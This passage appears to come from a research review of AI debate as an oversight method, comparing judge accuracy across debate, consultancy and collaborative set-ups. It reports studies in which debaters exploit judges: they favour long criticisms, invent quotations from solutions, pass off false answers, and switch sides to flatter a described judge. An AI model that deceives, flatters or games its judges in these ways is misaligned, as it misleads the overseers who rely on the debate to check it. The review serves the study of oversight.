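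The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when shown six random pixels and 88.9 per cent of the time after a debate, so honesty had an advantage even though the liar knew exactly how the judge would react. The liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it was allowed to change its answer, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent. Lies succeeded mostly where the judge was weak, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. The judge also had a protection that ordinary debate doesn't offer, because neither player could lie about what a pixel contained.

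Language models find a judge's weaknesses without anyone describing the judge to them. In early tests by Kenton and colleagues, the critic discovered that the judge favoured long criticisms and soon won on almost every problem. A word limit fixed this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the critic regularly invented quotations from the solution. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

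### Debaters that know who is judging

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested what models do when given a description of the judge. They first asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their views on moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. They then reworded the questions and kept 145 on which every model answered consistently.

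Each debater then chose a side after reading a description of a judge who would probably disagree with its earlier view. In one case, the model had put duty ahead of retribution, and the prompt described a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but they rarely switched when the prompt didn't describe the judge.

This is flattery in the choice of what to argue, before the debater writes any argument. The study can't show whether it works, because the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective and never played the character the debaters were adapting to.

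All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they had said they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is hard, but the judge's own opinions may explain it. When several pairs of models debated the same question, the judge chose the same side about 85 per cent of the time, whichever model defended it. If the judge tended to share the debaters' original views, a debater arguing for its own view would usually have the easier side. The quality of the arguments doesn't explain the advantage, because when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model, it tended to rate those that went against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

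Speaking second helped in five of the six pairings. The second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument before answering and also had the last word, so the study can't separate the effects of these two advantages. Either way, a good forecast of the opponent's argument should be more useful when both sides write at the same time, because neither can read the other's latest argument first.

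None of these results measures the judge's accuracy, because the questions had no agreed right answers.

### Letting the opponent change its mind

A debater that must defend one answer to the end can't concede when its opponent is right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with one in which two models look for the source of their disagreement and may adopt each other's answer. Each model then has an opponent that it can also persuade.

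The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows the judges' average accuracy.

| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from the two models | 57.0% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

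Debate did about as well as choosing between the two models' answers at random, and worse than letting each model argue without seeing the other's case. Resolving the disagreement did better than debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, and in 11 of 12 when Jiang and colleagues balanced the questions so that each model was right about half the time.

The judge contributed very little to this improvement. The models nearly always reached agreement, and in the cases that Jiang and colleagues checked with GPT-4o-mini, the judge accepted the shared answer 605 of 607 times. It almost never rejected a wrong answer that both models had settled on. The method therefore relies on the models being honest and good at recognising a better argument, which is a strong assumption for a method of oversight. For one of the two pairs of models, the method's advantage over debate also disappeared when the judge was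 stronger.

Jiang and colleagues then tried a variation similar to ToMAP's attitude predictor. In each round, one model wrote up to four candidate messages, and the opposing model scored how strongly each would push it to switch. It was instructed to ignore whether the messages were true. The highest-scoring message went into the conversation. This method uses the opponent's own estimate of its reaction instead of a forecast. The table shows how many of 126 science questions the judge got right.

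| Candidates per message | GPT-4o's messages selected | Claude Sonnet 4's messages selected |
|---|---|---|
| One (no selection) | 85 | 85 |
| Two | 90 | 87 |
| Four | 89 | 84 |

The changes are small enough that chance could explain them, and having four candidates was never better than having two. The changes are also hard to explain by persuasion. GPT-4o was wrong on about 60 per cent of these questions, so making it more persuasive should have led Claude, the judge, to make more mistakes, but Claude's accuracy rose slightly.

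Instructing one of the models to make the other feel validated barely changed the number of correct answers, which was 85 or 86. Flattery may have little effect on a model that can check the argument for itself, but this result doesn't show that flattering a judge would be equally harmless.

### Human judges and weaker models

Debate can be used for oversight only if the judge is willing to give up a mistaken belief. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims in three short turns each. The researchers recorded what the judges believed beforehand but did not tell the debaters.

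The human judges were not experts, and roughly half began with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after one debate. Accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among people who instead questioned a single model arguing for one answer.

Only the first change was statistically significant, but as with Hadoux and colleagues' student-fees chatbot, that doesn't prove that the two methods differ. The final scores are nine points apart, and the debate group had more room to improve. The result is still good evidence that a debate can help people correct themselves when the debaters have no information about those people's beliefs.

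The table compares people with some of the model judges, which in these tests had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Most of the models already knew most of the answers, so a debate could do more to mislead them than to correct them.

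Tests in which the prompt gave half of the model judges a false belief allow a closer comparison. The judges' combined accuracy started at about 50 per cent. After the debate, it rose by ten points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven for GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4 again did slightly worse. So the paper's title is too sweeping, though none of these gains matched the 16 points for people. A model may also keep a belief given in its prompt because it treats the belief as an instruction, which is different from being hard to persuade.

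Accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent with one person's verdict to 65.3 per cent when small groups voted and more confident members' votes counted for more. A varied panel might also be harder to flatter, because an appeal to one member's beliefs could put off another, but the debaters in this study had no opportunity to try.

### The missing test of an objection predictor

No published study appears to have added an explicit objection predictor to an oversight debate and measured the judge's accuracy. Debaters usually respond to what has already been said. For example, the instructions in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tell a debater to list the criticisms its opponent has already made, then answer them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a four-point gain in accuracy from training debaters against themselves.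 The debaters may have learned to anticipate each other, but better evidence or clearer writing could also explain the gain.

A predictor could raise a debater's win rate without making the judge more accurate. When one of two answers is right and the judge must choose between them, the judge's accuracy is how often the debater with the right answer wins. If a predictor helps both debaters equally, accuracy stays the same. It rises only if foreseeing objections helps the truthful debater more, and it falls if the main effect is to help a liar prepare excuses.

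Anticipating the opponent may have only a small effect when the judge can check answers for itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debates about computer code and logic puzzles. Adding a critic made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. If the judge gets nearly all the benefit from the critic's first statement, predicting the replies to that statement can't add much.

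When Kenton and colleagues made their judge much weaker by stopping it from reasoning at length, letting the solver answer the critic made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate. The extra turn had brought no advantage with the ordinary judge. A solver that anticipated the criticism might get some of the same benefit by answering it in the original solution. But it would be harder to prepare for the invented quotations that the weak judge often accepted, because a critic that makes things up can object to almost anything.
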